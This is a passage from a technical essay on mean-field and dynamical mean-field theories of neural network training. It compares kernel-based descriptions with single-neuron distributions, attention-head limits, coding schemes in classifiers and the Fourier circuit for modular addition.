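$$W_{ji}(t)-W_{ji}(0)=\frac{\gamma_0}{\sqrt N}\int_0^t\sum_{\alpha}\Delta_\alpha(s)\,g_{j\alpha}(s)\,\varphi(h_{i\alpha}(s))\,ds$$

The sum runs over the training examples $\alpha$, $\Delta_\alpha(s)$ is the network's error on example $\alpha$ at time $s$, and $g_{j\alpha}(s)$ is the gradient signal at neuron $j$. With a width of 10,000 and $\gamma_0=1$, a weight that started at about one moves by about 0.01. But the changes are aligned with the activations that produced them, so when a similar input arrives, the 10,000 small contributions add up to about 100 instead of cancelling. Dividing by $\sqrt N$ leaves a change of about one in the preactivation,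 as large as its random starting value.

As $\gamma_0$ goes to zero, the preactivations stop changing and the theory reduces to the lazy limit. Huang and Deng note that whether a sharp transition separates lazy from feature-learning networks depends on the model. In this theory, the transition is smooth as $\gamma_0$ increases. Simon and colleagues write that researchers now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features.

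Bordelon and Pehlevan exactly solve the case of a linear network with one hidden layer, trained on inputs that are orthogonal to one another. For two such inputs with correct outputs +1 and −1, the kernel before training is 1 for each input with itself and 0 between the two. With $\gamma_0=2$, their formula gives 2 and −1 after training, so the hidden layer now represents the two inputs as partly opposite, like their correct outputs. The kernel's growth speeds up learning, so the rate at which the error shrinks rises from 2 to 6. In the lazy limit, the kernel doesn't change and the rate stays at 2.

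### The history of one neuron

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) describes a neuron by its preactivations and gradient signals on the training examples at every moment of training. The length of this record does not depend on the width. Theorists summarise a layer with two kernels, one for activations and one for gradient signals:

$$\Phi^{\ell}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)=\frac1N\sum_i\varphi(h^{\ell}_{i\mu}(t))\,\varphi(h^{\ell}_{i\alpha}(s)),\qquad G^{\ell}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)=\frac1N\sum_i g^{\ell}_{i\mu}(t)\,g^{\ell}_{i\alpha}(s)$$

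Each compares the layer's activity on example $\mu$ at time $t$ with its activity on example $\alpha$ at time $s$. Two times are needed because the weights accumulate past updates. An update at time $s$ depends on the activations at that time, and its effect at time $t$ depends on how similar the current activations are to those earlier ones.

Now take one neuron in layer $\ell$, and drop its index. Inserting the formula for the learned weights into its preactivation gives

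$$h_\mu(t)=u_\mu(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_\alpha\Big[\Delta_\alpha(s)\,\Phi^{\ell-1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)+A^{\ell-1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)\Big]g_\alpha(s)\,ds$$

The first term, u, comes from the starting weights. It is Gaussian because it is a sum of very many random contributions, and its covariance is the kernel $\Phi^{\ell-1}$ of the layer below. The term with $\Delta\Phi$ is the effect of learning. It contains the neuron's own past gradient signals g, so two neurons that start with different random terms also learn differently.

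A second equation governs the signal that travels backwards. Write $g=\varphi'(h)\,z$, where z is the part that arrives from the layer above. Then

$$z_\mu(t)=r_\mu(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_\alpha\Big[\Delta_\alpha(s)\,G^{\ell+1}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)+B^{\ell}_{\mu\alpha}(t,s)\Big]\varphi(h_\alpha(s))\,ds$$

where r is Gaussian with covariance $G^{\ell+1}$.

The response terms A and B arise because the network uses each initial weight in both the forward and backward passes. Neuron j sends its gradient signal down to neuron i through $W_{ji}$, and the signal changes neuron i's later activation by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. That change returns to neuron j through the same weight, so it picks up a total factor of $W_{ji}^2$. Because $W_{ji}^2$ is never negative, the contributions from all N neurons in the layer below add up instead of cancelling. Each is of order 1/N, so their sum is of order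 one. A measures the strength of this feedback for gradient signals that go down and return, and B measures it for activations that go up and return.

Some earlier theories left the echo out by treating the forward and backward weights as unrelated. Bordelon and Pehlevan compared that approximation with the full theory on a linear network of five hidden layers with 1,000 neurons each, trained on 100 examples with $\gamma_0=1$. The full theory followed the real training curve, while the approximation and a power series in $\gamma_0$ departed from it. The echo is also relevant to the independence objection, because each neuron's equation includes the rest of the network's reaction to that neuron.

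### Solving for neurons and kernels together

The neuron's equations require the kernels, and the kernels are averages over neurons. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore solve for both in a loop:

1. Guess the kernels and response terms for every layer and every pair of times.
2. Draw many random pairs u and r with the covariances that the kernels prescribe, and solve the two equations for each pair. Each solution is the history of one sampled neuron.
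3. Average over the sampled neurons to get new kernels and response terms.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the kernels stop changing.

The sampled neurons never interact within a pass, like the separately trained neurons in Vaintrob and Greenspan's experiment. The background in that experiment was a finished network, whereas here it covers all of training from the random initialization, and the loop computes it without training any network.

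The derivation explains why a fixed set of kernels exists. The probability that random starting weights give a network with kernels q is proportional to $e^{N S(q)}$, where S does not depend on the width N. As N grows, all kernels except those at a stationary point of S become exponentially unlikely, and the equations above are the conditions for that point. The argument uses methods from physics and is not a rigorous proof, but Yang and Hu had earlier reached the same random process by another method.

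For the kernel objection, it matters which of these quantities a user of the theory needs. The kernels alone determine what the network outputs, since

$$\frac{df_\mu}{dt}=\sum_\alpha K_{\mu\alpha}\,\Delta_\alpha,\qquad K_{\mu\alpha}=\sum_{\ell}G^{\ell+1}_{\mu\alpha}\,\Phi^{\ell}_{\mu\alpha}$$

with all kernels taken at the current time. In some networks, including ReLU networks trained with a penalty on large weights, the final network is even an exact kernel method that uses the kernel it has learned. But to find the kernels of a nonlinear network, one has to compute the distribution of its neurons on the way. Deep linear networks are the exception. Their preactivations remain Gaussian during training, so the kernels fix the whole distribution, and the equations close without any sampling of neurons. In a nonlinear network with $\gamma_0$ above zero, the preactivations are generally not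 Gaussian, and many different distributions could share a kernel.

The solution therefore gives the probability distribution of a neuron's whole trajectory on all the training examples jointly. We can use the sampled neurons to find what fraction respond only to the third image, or what fraction switched from one class of images to another halfway through training. The "typical" neuron is a random draw from this distribution, not an average neuron.

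The solution also describes the learned connections statistically. The learned part of the weight between two neurons in adjacent layers depends only on their two trajectories and the errors. Neurons whose histories match in the right way acquire a positive connection, and the theory gives the distribution of such pairs. It does not identify individual neurons, so it cannot be used to tell whether neuron 17 is the curve detector. It also spreads the learned connections over the entire population, with each weight moving by only about $1/\sqrt N$. An experimenter inspecting individual weights in this regime would therefore mostly see their random starting values.

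### How closely trained networks follow the equations

In their most direct test, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons on ten images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The theory predicted the loss curves, the kernels over time, and the histograms of preactivations before and after training. When they varied the width, the kernels agreed almost perfectly with the theory at about 500 neurons and above. The histograms are the most relevant result here because they test the neuron distribution itself, not only an average over it.

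They also trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors at every position in an image, to tell two CIFAR classes apart. With $\gamma_0$ fixed, networks with 250 and 500 channels (the convolutional counterpart of width) had nearly the same loss, test error and last-layer kernel throughout training. Larger values of $\gamma_0$ led to faster training and larger changes in the kernel. They did not solve the equations for these networks, so this is weaker evidence. It confirms only one consequence of the equations, that width hardly matters at fixed $\gamma_0$.

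Solving the equations would have taken too much computation. For P examples and T time steps, each kernel has $P^2T^2$ entries, and the computing time grows as $P^3T^3$. With 50,000 images and 1,000 steps, each kernel would have 2.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. Solving the equations takes less computation than training the network only if the width is much larger than P times T. The theory also assumes that the number of examples and the training time stay fixed while the width grows, which is far from how people train large models.

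Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated the effects of finite width. A kernel in a finite layer is an average over N neurons, so it fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt N$ from one random start to another. A kernel that is slightly too large changes the errors, which changes how the neurons learn and so alters the kernels in every layer later in training. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the calculation on 1,000 two-layer networks of width 256, each trained on a single example. The squared deviation from the infinite-width theory fell as 1/N, and its size matched the prediction throughout training. Networks that learned features more strongly varied less in their test predictions, so feature learning brought them closer to the infinite-width limit.

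The corrections grow with depth, because fluctuations build up from layer to layer. They also grow with the number of training examples, P, because each example adds its own noise. In a simple linear model with unrelated inputs, the variance grows as P/N, where N is the width, and the leading correction fails once P is comparable to N. Large learning rates were less of a problem. In a simple network, the kernel grew until training became unstable and then oscillated around the threshold. The fluctuations between networks shrank, and the infinite-width equations still predicted the oscillation.

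The calculation was less successful for six-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained eight networks of each width and averaged their outputs, which removes most of the variation between random starts. The averaged narrow networks still learned more slowly and ended with larger errors than the wide ones, so finite width changes the average network as well as adding variation between runs. For large N, the shift in training speed was proportional to 1/N, as the leading correction predicts, but this relationship failed at widths of around 100 and below. The complete correction also requires too much computation for realistic data, because its matrix has on the order of $T^4P^4$ entries.

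### A theory of the same name that averages over data

Physicists and statisticians also use the name dynamical mean-field theory for a different calculation. Bordelon and Pehlevan keep the training examples fixed, let the number of neurons grow, and average over the starting weights. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani fix the number of neurons, let the number of examples and the input dimension grow together, and average over random data. They make the network wide only afterwards, so their statistical treatment relies on the large number of examples and input coordinates rather than neurons.

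Montanari and Urbani use Gaussian noise as inputs, and the correct output depends on a single hidden direction, with some noise added. To make the equations solvable, they replace the network's error on each example, a random function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. The covariance depends on the hidden weights only through the overlaps of the neurons with one another and with the hidden direction. They report that this simplified model captures the behaviour of actual networks well.

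For a wide network of N neurons with 1/N scaling, they find three stages of training. In the first, which lasts a fixed time, the neurons learn the hidden direction, and the training error and the error on new data fall together. In the second, the training error keeps falling slowly while the outgoing weights grow, and the gap between the two errors stays small. In the third, which begins after a time proportional to N, the network starts to fit the noise in the labels, and its error on new data rises to that of a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data. The network loses the feature it had learned, which they call feature unlearning.

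The order of the limits therefore affects what a theory can describe. A mean-field limit that fixes the training time and then sends the width to infinity describes only the first stage. A network of 1,000 neurons may go through all the stages if it is trained for thousands of units of time on the same noisy examples. Its neurons would then match the mean-field distribution early in training and depart from it later, so a comparison with the theory has to state both the training time and the network's width.

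The width can also grow in proportion to the input dimension. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) studies this case for a two-layer network that learns to copy another network of the same kind. Early in training, the overlaps between the neurons of the two networks are approximately Gaussian, and a few collective variables describe the whole process. These variables track how well the network has learned the linear and quadratic parts of the target. This description fails when individual neurons start to specialise, each aligning with a particular feature of the target. Learning the linear and quadratic parts first speeds up specialisation, because it filters out some of the noise in the gradients.

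A Gaussian summary with a few variables fails at this point, though Weaver's scheme would suggest a broader failure. A neuron distribution need not be Gaussian and can have a separate peak for each feature that neurons specialise in.

### Attention heads that become copies

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine layers of ordinary neurons with attention heads. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the word it is processing and a list called a key for each word it can see. It takes the inner product of the query with each key as a score, and the scores decide how much information the head copies from each word. Let n be the length of the keys and queries, and H the number of heads in a layer. The score is

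$$a=\frac{1}{n^{c}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_i\,q_i$$

where standard transformers use c = 1/2. A layer can grow by having longer keys and queries or by having more heads. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, extended DMFT to both.

If n grows while the number of heads stays fixed, they found that training by stochastic gradient descent has a stable limit only for c = 1. With c = 1/2, the backpropagated gradients diverge after two or more training steps. But c = 1 makes the heads in a layer identical in the limit, so sixteen heads compute the same thing as one. At the start of training, keys and queries are unrelated random vectors, so their inner product is about $\sqrt n$ in size, and dividing by n reduces it to about $1/\sqrt n$. Every head therefore starts with scores near zero, and because the heads start alike, they receive the same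 updates and stay alike. Middle-layer neurons collapse under 1/N scaling for the same reason.

Bordelon and colleagues checked this by training image-recognising transformers for 2,500 steps. The variance of the scores across heads fell as $1/n^2$ with c = 1 but did not fall with c = 1/2. They then trained small language models for 10,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text. Adding heads helped about equally under both scalings, but lengthening the keys and queries helped substantially more with c = 1/2, which they attribute to the diversity of the heads. The kernels of the trained models were nearly the same under both scalings, apart from a slight difference at large n. So if the diversity of the heads does explain the gain, there is little sign of it in the kernels.

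With one common way of scaling deep transformers, sending both n and the number of layers to infinity keeps every attention score at zero throughout training. The attention layers then only average over all positions in the text.

### Infinitely many heads and the circuits they form

When the number of heads H grows and n stays fixed, the heads remain different from one another in the limit. Bordelon and colleagues show mathematically that, throughout training, the keys, queries and scores of each head follow a random process that is independent of the other heads and generally not Gaussian. Only averages over heads become deterministic, including the kernel of the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to. The limit works for either value of c. In a small image transformer with keys of length 4, the squared difference between the network's outputs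 and those of a stand-in for the infinite-head network shrank as 1/H early in training and more slowly later. The derivation covers stochastic gradient descent, but practitioners mostly train transformers with Adam.

The two limits have different consequences for circuits made of particular heads. Suppose a language model completes a repeated phrase using a head in layer 2 that records which word came before each word, and a head in layer 5 that uses those records to find the earlier occurrence. In the limit of long keys and queries, heads in different layers can still have different functions, so this circuit could survive. But every head in layer 2 would have the same function, so a circuit that needs two kinds of head in one layer has no counterpart in that limit.

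With infinitely many heads, both kinds can coexist, but the circuit then connects populations of heads, with some fraction of layer 2 making the notes and some fraction of layer 5 using them. No head in layer 5 depends on a particular head in layer 2, because all of them read from the residual stream, where the layer 2 outputs are already summed. If only one head in each layer performs its step no matter how many heads there are, it becomes a vanishing fraction of its layer and the few-neurons objection applies to it. Real transformers have few heads compared with their thousands of neurons. In a layer of sixteen heads, an average over heads still fluctuates by about a quarter of the typical difference between them, so the infinite-head limit is a much rougher approximation for heads than the infinite-width limit is for neurons.

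Theorists have since produced several versions of the many-head limit, and *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) notes that the result depends strongly on the scaling factors (the parameterization). Earlier work had shown that the output of an untrained attention layer becomes Gaussian when both its width and its number of heads go to infinity. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) keeps the number of heads finite, uses the usual $1/\sqrt n$ factor, and finds that the output remains non-Gaussian. The Gaussian result therefore comes from averaging over heads and does not hold for each head separately.

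Other papers treat attention heads as particles, as the mean-field equation treats neurons. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) proves that using $H$ heads drawn independently from a given distribution causes an error of at most roughly $1/\sqrt H$. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer with infinitely many layers by the distribution of its head parameters and gives conditions under which training converges.

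In *A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training*, Huan and Yuan (2026) derive the equation of motion for a single attention layer that predicts the next word. It has the same form as the equation for two-layer networks, except that the error is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual next word. They prove that the best loss with $H$ heads is within a constant times $1/\sqrt H$ of the best loss with any distribution of heads, and they bound how far a layer with finitely many heads can depart from the equation over a fixed training time. Their model has no ordinary neurons or residual stream, and it has only one layer, so it cannot contain a circuit that spans layers.

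Under some conditions, a population of identical heads is stable, so heads that start slightly apart move back together. Heads can therefore become copies even in a limit that allows them to differ, if the task does not favor different heads. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) proves that the opposite can also happen. In the case it describes, under assumptions about the starting weights, the attention of a second head moves entirely to a second feature. A distribution over heads can represent either outcome, with a single spike when the heads are copies and a separate spike for each feature when they attend to different features.

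## Three classes, one kernel, different neural codes

Theorists also raise the kernel objection. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), van Meegen and Sompolinsky write that theories of feature learning based on kernels "average out important structures at the single neuron level", citing Yang and Hu's infinite-width theory and the work of Bordelon and Pehlevan. They calculate what single neurons do in wide networks that have learned to classify inputs, and find that networks with different activation functions have similar kernels but neurons that behave very differently.

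### Two layers with the same kernel

Take a layer of 400 neurons and inputs from two classes, A and B. Suppose that one neuron has activation 20 on every input of class A, another has activation 20 on every input of class B, and the remaining 398 are silent. Now compare a second layer in which 200 neurons have activation √2 on class A and the other 200 have activation √2 on class B. The kernel entry for two inputs of class A is the same in both layers:

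$$\frac{1\times 20^2}{400}=\frac{200\times(\sqrt2)^2}{400}=1$$

The kernel entry for an input from class A and an input from class B is 0 in both layers. The layers can also compute the same function. If each neuron's outgoing weight to its own class equals its activation, both layers output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. But deleting one active neuron from the first layer reduces the output for a class to 0, while deleting one from the second changes the output by 0.005.

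The activations of the 400 neurons on one input form a vector with 400 coordinates, and a kernel entry is the inner product of two such vectors divided by 400. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every inner product unchanged, and one such rotation turns the first layer's activations into the second's. The kernel therefore determines the activations only up to a rotation. Each neuron's activation is one coordinate, so a rotation can change which neurons respond to which class.

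Van Meegen and Sompolinsky define a neuron's code as the set of classes that activate it, and a layer's coding scheme as the collection of its neurons' codes. With three classes, a neuron with the code 1-1-0 is active on the first two classes and silent on the third.

### Networks that sort random inputs

They study Bayesian networks of width N with 1/N scaling at the output. Such a network could cancel the 1/N factor with very large outgoing weights, so they narrow the prior on those weights as the number of training examples P increases. For a single hidden layer, the prior variance is 1/P. They also let P grow in proportion to N, whereas Bordelon and Pehlevan's DMFT keeps P fixed.

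The main task is artificial, with orthogonal inputs and random labels. Half of the inputs are in the first class and a quarter in each of the other two. Inputs of the same class share only their label, so any similarity between them in the hidden layer comes from training. The network has one output per class, with one target value for the correct class and a lower one for the wrong classes. The sigmoidal and ReLU networks had 500 neurons and 500 examples, and the linear networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and 200 examples. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky used Monte Carlo sampling to draw networks from the posterior at a very low temperature and compared the samples with their theory. To compare kernels, they gave all three kinds of network one hidden layer of 500 neurons and the same two-class task.

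In the theory, the neurons of a single hidden layer are independent draws from one distribution:

$$P(a,z)\;\propto\;P_0(a)\,P_0(z)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{\mu,r}t_{\mu r}\,a_r\,\varphi(z_\mu)\Big)$$

$z_\mu$ is the neuron's preactivation on example $\mu$, $a_r$ is its outgoing weight to output $r$, and $P_0$ is the prior. The number $t_{\mu r}$ is the network's remaining error on example $\mu$ and output $r$, divided by the temperature. It stays finite as the temperature goes to zero because the error shrinks in proportion to the temperature. As in the mean-field equation for two-layer networks, the neurons influence one another only through the shared error.

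The derivation of this formula is not fully secure. The standard argument for such limits assumes a fixed number of order parameters, but with 500 examples and three outputs, t contains 1,500 numbers, and that count grows with the network. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call their use of the argument ad hoc. They checked the result for linear networks by another method and found a missing term, which becomes negligible when P is large.

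### Graded, shared and sparse codes

In a linear network, $\varphi(z)=z$, every neuron responds to every class, with a strength that varies from neuron to neuron. The outgoing weights follow a bell curve, and a neuron's average activation on a class is proportional to its outgoing weight for that class. The hidden layers learn the classes. In the theory for the two-layer run, learning adds about 1.3 to the last layer's kernel between two inputs of the large class and about 1.6 between two inputs of a small one. In the first hidden layer it adds only about 0.1 and 0.2, and the class structure was hardly visible in the sampled activations.

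Sigmoidal neurons, whose activations run from 0 to 1, form groups. The theoretical distribution of a neuron's outgoing weights is a weighted sum of point masses:

$$P(a)=\sum_{\gamma}P_\gamma\,\delta(a-a_\gamma)$$

Each neuron has one of a few possible sets of outgoing weights $a_\gamma$, which determines its code, and a fraction $P_\gamma$ of the layer shares each set. When the target was 1 for the correct class and 1/2 for the others, the sampled layers contained the codes 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1, and a small group with the code 1-1-1, which the theory also predicted. An input of the first class activates the 1-1-0 and 1-0-1 neurons. Both groups raise the first output, and each also raises one of the other two outputs and lowers the remaining one.

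The point masses arise because the number of examples, P, is large. The logarithm of P(a) equals −P times an energy E(a) that stays about the same size as P grows, so the probability concentrates more tightly at the lowest points of E. With 500 examples, the peaks are roughly $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.04, wide. Two codes can coexist only if their energies are almost equal, because a difference of 0.02 would make one 22,000 times as common as the other. The errors t settle at values that balance the codes' energies, since a layer with a single code could not fit the labels.

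The set of codes also depends on details of the task that look unimportant. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky raised the target for the wrong classes in steps, with everything else unchanged:

| Target for wrong classes | Codes in the layer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1-0-0, 0-1-0, 0-0-1, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.3 | 1-0-0, 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.4 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1 |
| 0.5 | 1-1-0, 1-0-1, 0-1-1, 1-1-1 |

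The layer uses more codes than it needs. For the last row, the equations also have solutions with only three codes, but these have higher energy, so their posterior probability falls exponentially with the width.

Sigmoidal neurons produce the output together because the prior penalises the squares of their outgoing weights. In a layer of 500, a single neuron with activation 1 would need an outgoing weight of 500 to produce an output of 1, and the square of that weight is 250,000. If 500 neurons each have a weight of 1, the squares add up to 500. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports a related result, that a layer trained with a penalty on the weights contains at most a finite number of different neurons, however wide it is.

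In ReLU networks, a few neurons code for the classes instead. In the three-class task, three neurons each responded to one class, while the other 497 all had the same small outgoing weights and responded similarly to every class. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call the three neurons outliers and the rest the bulk. An outlier's activations and outgoing weights are both of order $\sqrt N$, about 22 in this layer. Their product is about 500, which cancels the factor 1/N, so one neuron can determine the output for a class by itself.

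The small number of outliers seems to come from the randomness of sampling; the penalty on the weights does not explain it. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so a neuron can make the same contribution to the output with a larger activation and a smaller outgoing weight. At the balance that minimises the penalty, the penalty is proportional to the product of the two. One neuron with a product of 500 therefore has the same penalty as 100 neurons with a product of 5 each. Sampling favours the first arrangement because a neuron that codes for one class should be inactive on inputs from the others, while a random ReLU neuron is active on about half of them. Each additional coding neuron thus rules out a great many settings of the weights, so the posterior favours networks in which most neurons do not code for a class.

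### Why a neuron keeps its code

Renumbering the neurons of a layer, together with their weights, changes neither the network's function nor its posterior probability. Any solution therefore has a huge number of equally probable copies with the neurons' roles swapped. Across these copies, every neuron has the same distribution of codes. Neuron 17 from the first section, for example, responds to curves in some training runs and to edges in others.

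At low temperature, in a large network, the sampler does not visit all the copies. To exchange the codes of two sigmoidal neurons, it would have to move their outgoing weights through the extremely improbable values between the peaks. Each neuron in the last hidden layer therefore kept its code for the whole sampling run, and physicists say that the permutation symmetry is broken. The standard example is a cooled magnet, which points one way and stays there although the laws that govern its atoms favour no direction. The symmetry breaks only below a critical temperature. In the sigmoidal networks there was no code at a temperature of 0.08, part of the layer had codes at 0.07, and at 0.01 the coding scheme was the same as at the lowest temperature tested.

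In a linear network, one can rotate the hidden activations in any way and adjust the weights to match without changing the network's function or probability. Because rotations are continuous, no barrier separates these solutions, and each neuron's outgoing weights kept drifting during sampling. The nonlinear activation functions act on each neuron separately, which singles out the coordinate axes, even though rotations leave the kernel unchanged.

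In sigmoidal networks with two hidden layers, the neurons of the last layer kept their codes during sampling, but those of the first layer exchanged codes. After van Meegen and Sompolinsky reordered the neurons, the first layer looked the same at the end of the run as at the beginning. The distribution of codes had stayed the same even though individual neurons had changed theirs. In the ReLU networks, the outliers of both layers kept their identities.

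The codes add detail to neural collapse, a well-known pattern in trained classifiers that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. In neural collapse, the last layer's activations become nearly identical for all training inputs of a class, and the class averages move to equal distances and angles from one another. The class averages in the sigmoidal and ReLU networks have this arrangement, although individual neurons still fluctuate around them. But rotating the activations changes neither the kernel nor whether a layer counts as collapsed, so a collapsed layer could have shared codes, sparse codes or no recognisable codes at all.

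### Whether a theory of one neuron answers the objection

For the sigmoidal network, the objection holds for the kernel but not for the neuron distribution. The kernel doesn't show that the layer consists of four groups, whereas P(a) gives the groups, their outgoing weights and their shares of the layer, including the small 1-1-1 group. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky criticize kernel theories for leaving out this information, but they recover it with another mean-field calculation, based on a theory of independent neurons that they call a mean-field theory.

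This criticism is less fair to DMFT than to a description that gives only the kernel. A code is a pattern in one neuron's responses to the training examples, and DMFT gives the joint distribution of those responses, so one could sample neurons from it and count how many have each code. Bordelon and Pehlevan write that any observable of the network can be computed from the kernels and response terms that their procedure returns. Their published test is only a partial check, because it compares histograms of preactivations, which do not show which images activate the same neuron.

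It is harder to say whether DMFT would reproduce these particular codes. Its equations extend to weight penalties and training with noise, which the Bayesian setting combines, but they hold for a fixed number of examples and a fixed training time. In the Bayesian theory, the peaks sharpen as the number of examples grows. With ten examples, as in Bordelon and Pehlevan's test on images, the peaks would be about 0.3 wide and might merge.

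The ReLU outliers are a more serious problem for the neuron distribution. There are three at any width, so as $N$ grows the distribution of a randomly chosen neuron approaches that of the bulk, which carries almost no information about the task. The kernel keeps this information. An outlier with activation of order $\sqrt N$ adds $(\sqrt N)^2/N$, or about one, to the kernel entries of its class at any width, so the three classes remain visible as blocks. To handle the outliers, van Meegen and Sompolinsky separate a few neurons from the rest at the start of the calculation and give them their own equations.

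DMFT in its usual form would not produce such neurons. Its typical neuron starts with a preactivation of about one, and even if that grew exponentially at a rate $r$, it would take time $\ln N/(2r)$ to reach $\sqrt N$. The limit fixes the training time before sending the width $N$ to infinity, so the outliers never have time to form. The few-neurons objection therefore applies fully to this network, because the limiting distribution omits the neurons that solve the task.

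### What the codes do for new inputs

A striking neural code does not necessarily improve a network's performance on its task. For a network drawn at random from the posterior, the expected squared error on a new input is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions across sampled networks. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky proved that in linear networks the average prediction is the same as in the lazy limit, even though the networks learn strong features. Feature learning reduces only the variance, and averaging the outputs of many lazy networks would give the same reduction.

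The nonlinear networks did only slightly better on this measure. On MNIST images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, with 100 neurons and 100 training images, the feature-learning networks had lower errors than the corresponding Gaussian process, and their codes mostly carried over to new images. But van Meegen and Sompolinsky attribute the improvement mainly to lower variance, and report that the average prediction was not significantly better than one based on random features.

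In a harder test, a sigmoidal network trained on 100 greyscale photographs from three classes of CIFAR-10 again formed clean shared codes on the training images. On new images, the codes disappeared and the predictions were almost random. A clean code on the training set is therefore weak evidence that a network has found a useful feature. The main task had already pointed to this, because codes formed there even though the labels were random and there was no feature to find. With all 50,000 training images and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, accuracy over the ten classes reached 0.45, compared with 0.10 for guessing.

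Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) find a similar separation between features and predictions in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*. They study Bayesian networks with one hidden layer and $1/\sqrt N$ scaling at the output, with the number of examples growing in proportion to the width. The average prediction is still that of a Gaussian process with a rescaled prior, but the hidden weights develop correlations that depend on the data. Each kernel entry shifts by only about 1/N, too little to reveal this learning on its own, but the shifts line up with the labels and together change the distance between the average activations of the two classes by a finite amount. For 1,000 images of airplanes and cars, this distance was largest at an intermediate temperature, and the peak almost vanished when they randomised the labels.

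The coding schemes also depend on an unusual way of training. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky suggest that they went unnoticed because they need a prior on the outgoing weights that narrows as the dataset grows. In ordinary training this corresponds to a weight penalty whose strength depends on the number of examples, and they know of no common practice that uses one. The long noisy sampling seems to matter less. In networks of 100 neurons, plain gradient descent on the same objective reached the sigmoidal scheme, apart from a few stray neurons in some runs. In ReLU networks it produced a less sparse coding scheme from every starting point they tried. They suspect that it gets stuck in local minima that noise would help it leave. The theory for ReLU networks also covers only one hidden layer, and for the MNIST digits it ignores the bulk to keep the calculation manageable.

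Specialised neurons can do more than reduce variance on tasks that favour specialisation. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on data from 25 clusters. The correct output depended on a different direction in the input space for each cluster, so no small set of directions was enough for all the inputs. They counted a neuron as specialised if its incoming weights pointed almost entirely along one cluster's centre and that cluster's own direction. Of the roughly 3,900 active ReLU neurons, 16 percent were specialised, compared with none when they randomised the weights' directions. About two thirds of the specialised neurons got more than half of their squared activation from their own cluster, compared with the 4 percent expected if activation were spread evenly across clusters.

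As in the Bayesian networks, the activation function made a large difference. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, only about 430 neurons were active. Of these, 78 percent were specialised, but fewer than half of the specialised neurons responded mainly to their own cluster. With ReGLU, in which one set of weights switches the output of another on or off, 96 percent of the specialised neurons did.

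Abedsoltan and colleagues then compared the networks with the Recursive Feature Machine, a kernel method that learns which input directions matter but uses the same directions for every input. The two performed about equally well with one or two clusters, and the networks did better with more. In a simplified setting, they prove that a network can approach the lowest possible error with a number of examples that grows as a power of the number of clusters, while any method with one global set of directions needs a number that grows faster than every power. This is an advantage over kernels restricted to a few directions shared by all inputs. A network's own learned kernel has no such restriction, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit that kernel would retain without the individual neurons.

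## Modular addition and its Fourier circuit

We can test whether a theory leaves out a network's mechanism only if we already understand that mechanism, as we do for some networks trained on modular addition. In 2023 Neel Nanda and other mechanistic interpretability researchers trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo p and reverse-engineered the method it had learned. Later that year three physicists published a mean-field theory of a two-layer network learning the same task, so we can compare a calculated neuron distribution with a known circuit.

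### Addition on a circle

Adding a and b modulo p means keeping the remainder after dividing their sum by p, as on a clock face with p hours. For example, if p = 23, then 15 + 12 = 27 becomes 4. The network receives a and b as arbitrary labels, so at the start of training it has no information that 15 comes after 14. It outputs a score for each of the p possible answers c.

Nanda and colleagues found that the transformer places the numbers on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle $2\pi ka/p$, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. A school identity then turns products into a sum of angles:

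$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

Going past a full turn returns to the same point on the circle, which takes care of the remainder. The score of each candidate answer adds up the results from several frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k\cos\!\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p\big)$$

Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. With one frequency the margin is narrow, since for p = 23 the highest-scoring wrong answers reach about 0.96. Which wrong answers score highest depends on the frequency, so adding frequencies separates the correct answer from the rest. There are (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies, or 11 for p = 23. If the network used all of them equally, the correct answer would score 11 and every other answer −0.5. Researchers call this method a Fourier circuit because it builds the answer from waves.

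### Learning late

Networks often learn this circuit long after they have fitted their training data, a delay called grokking. They first get the training examples right while failing on new ones, and after much more training their accuracy on new examples rises abruptly. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022 on small algorithmic datasets, where weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, was essential.

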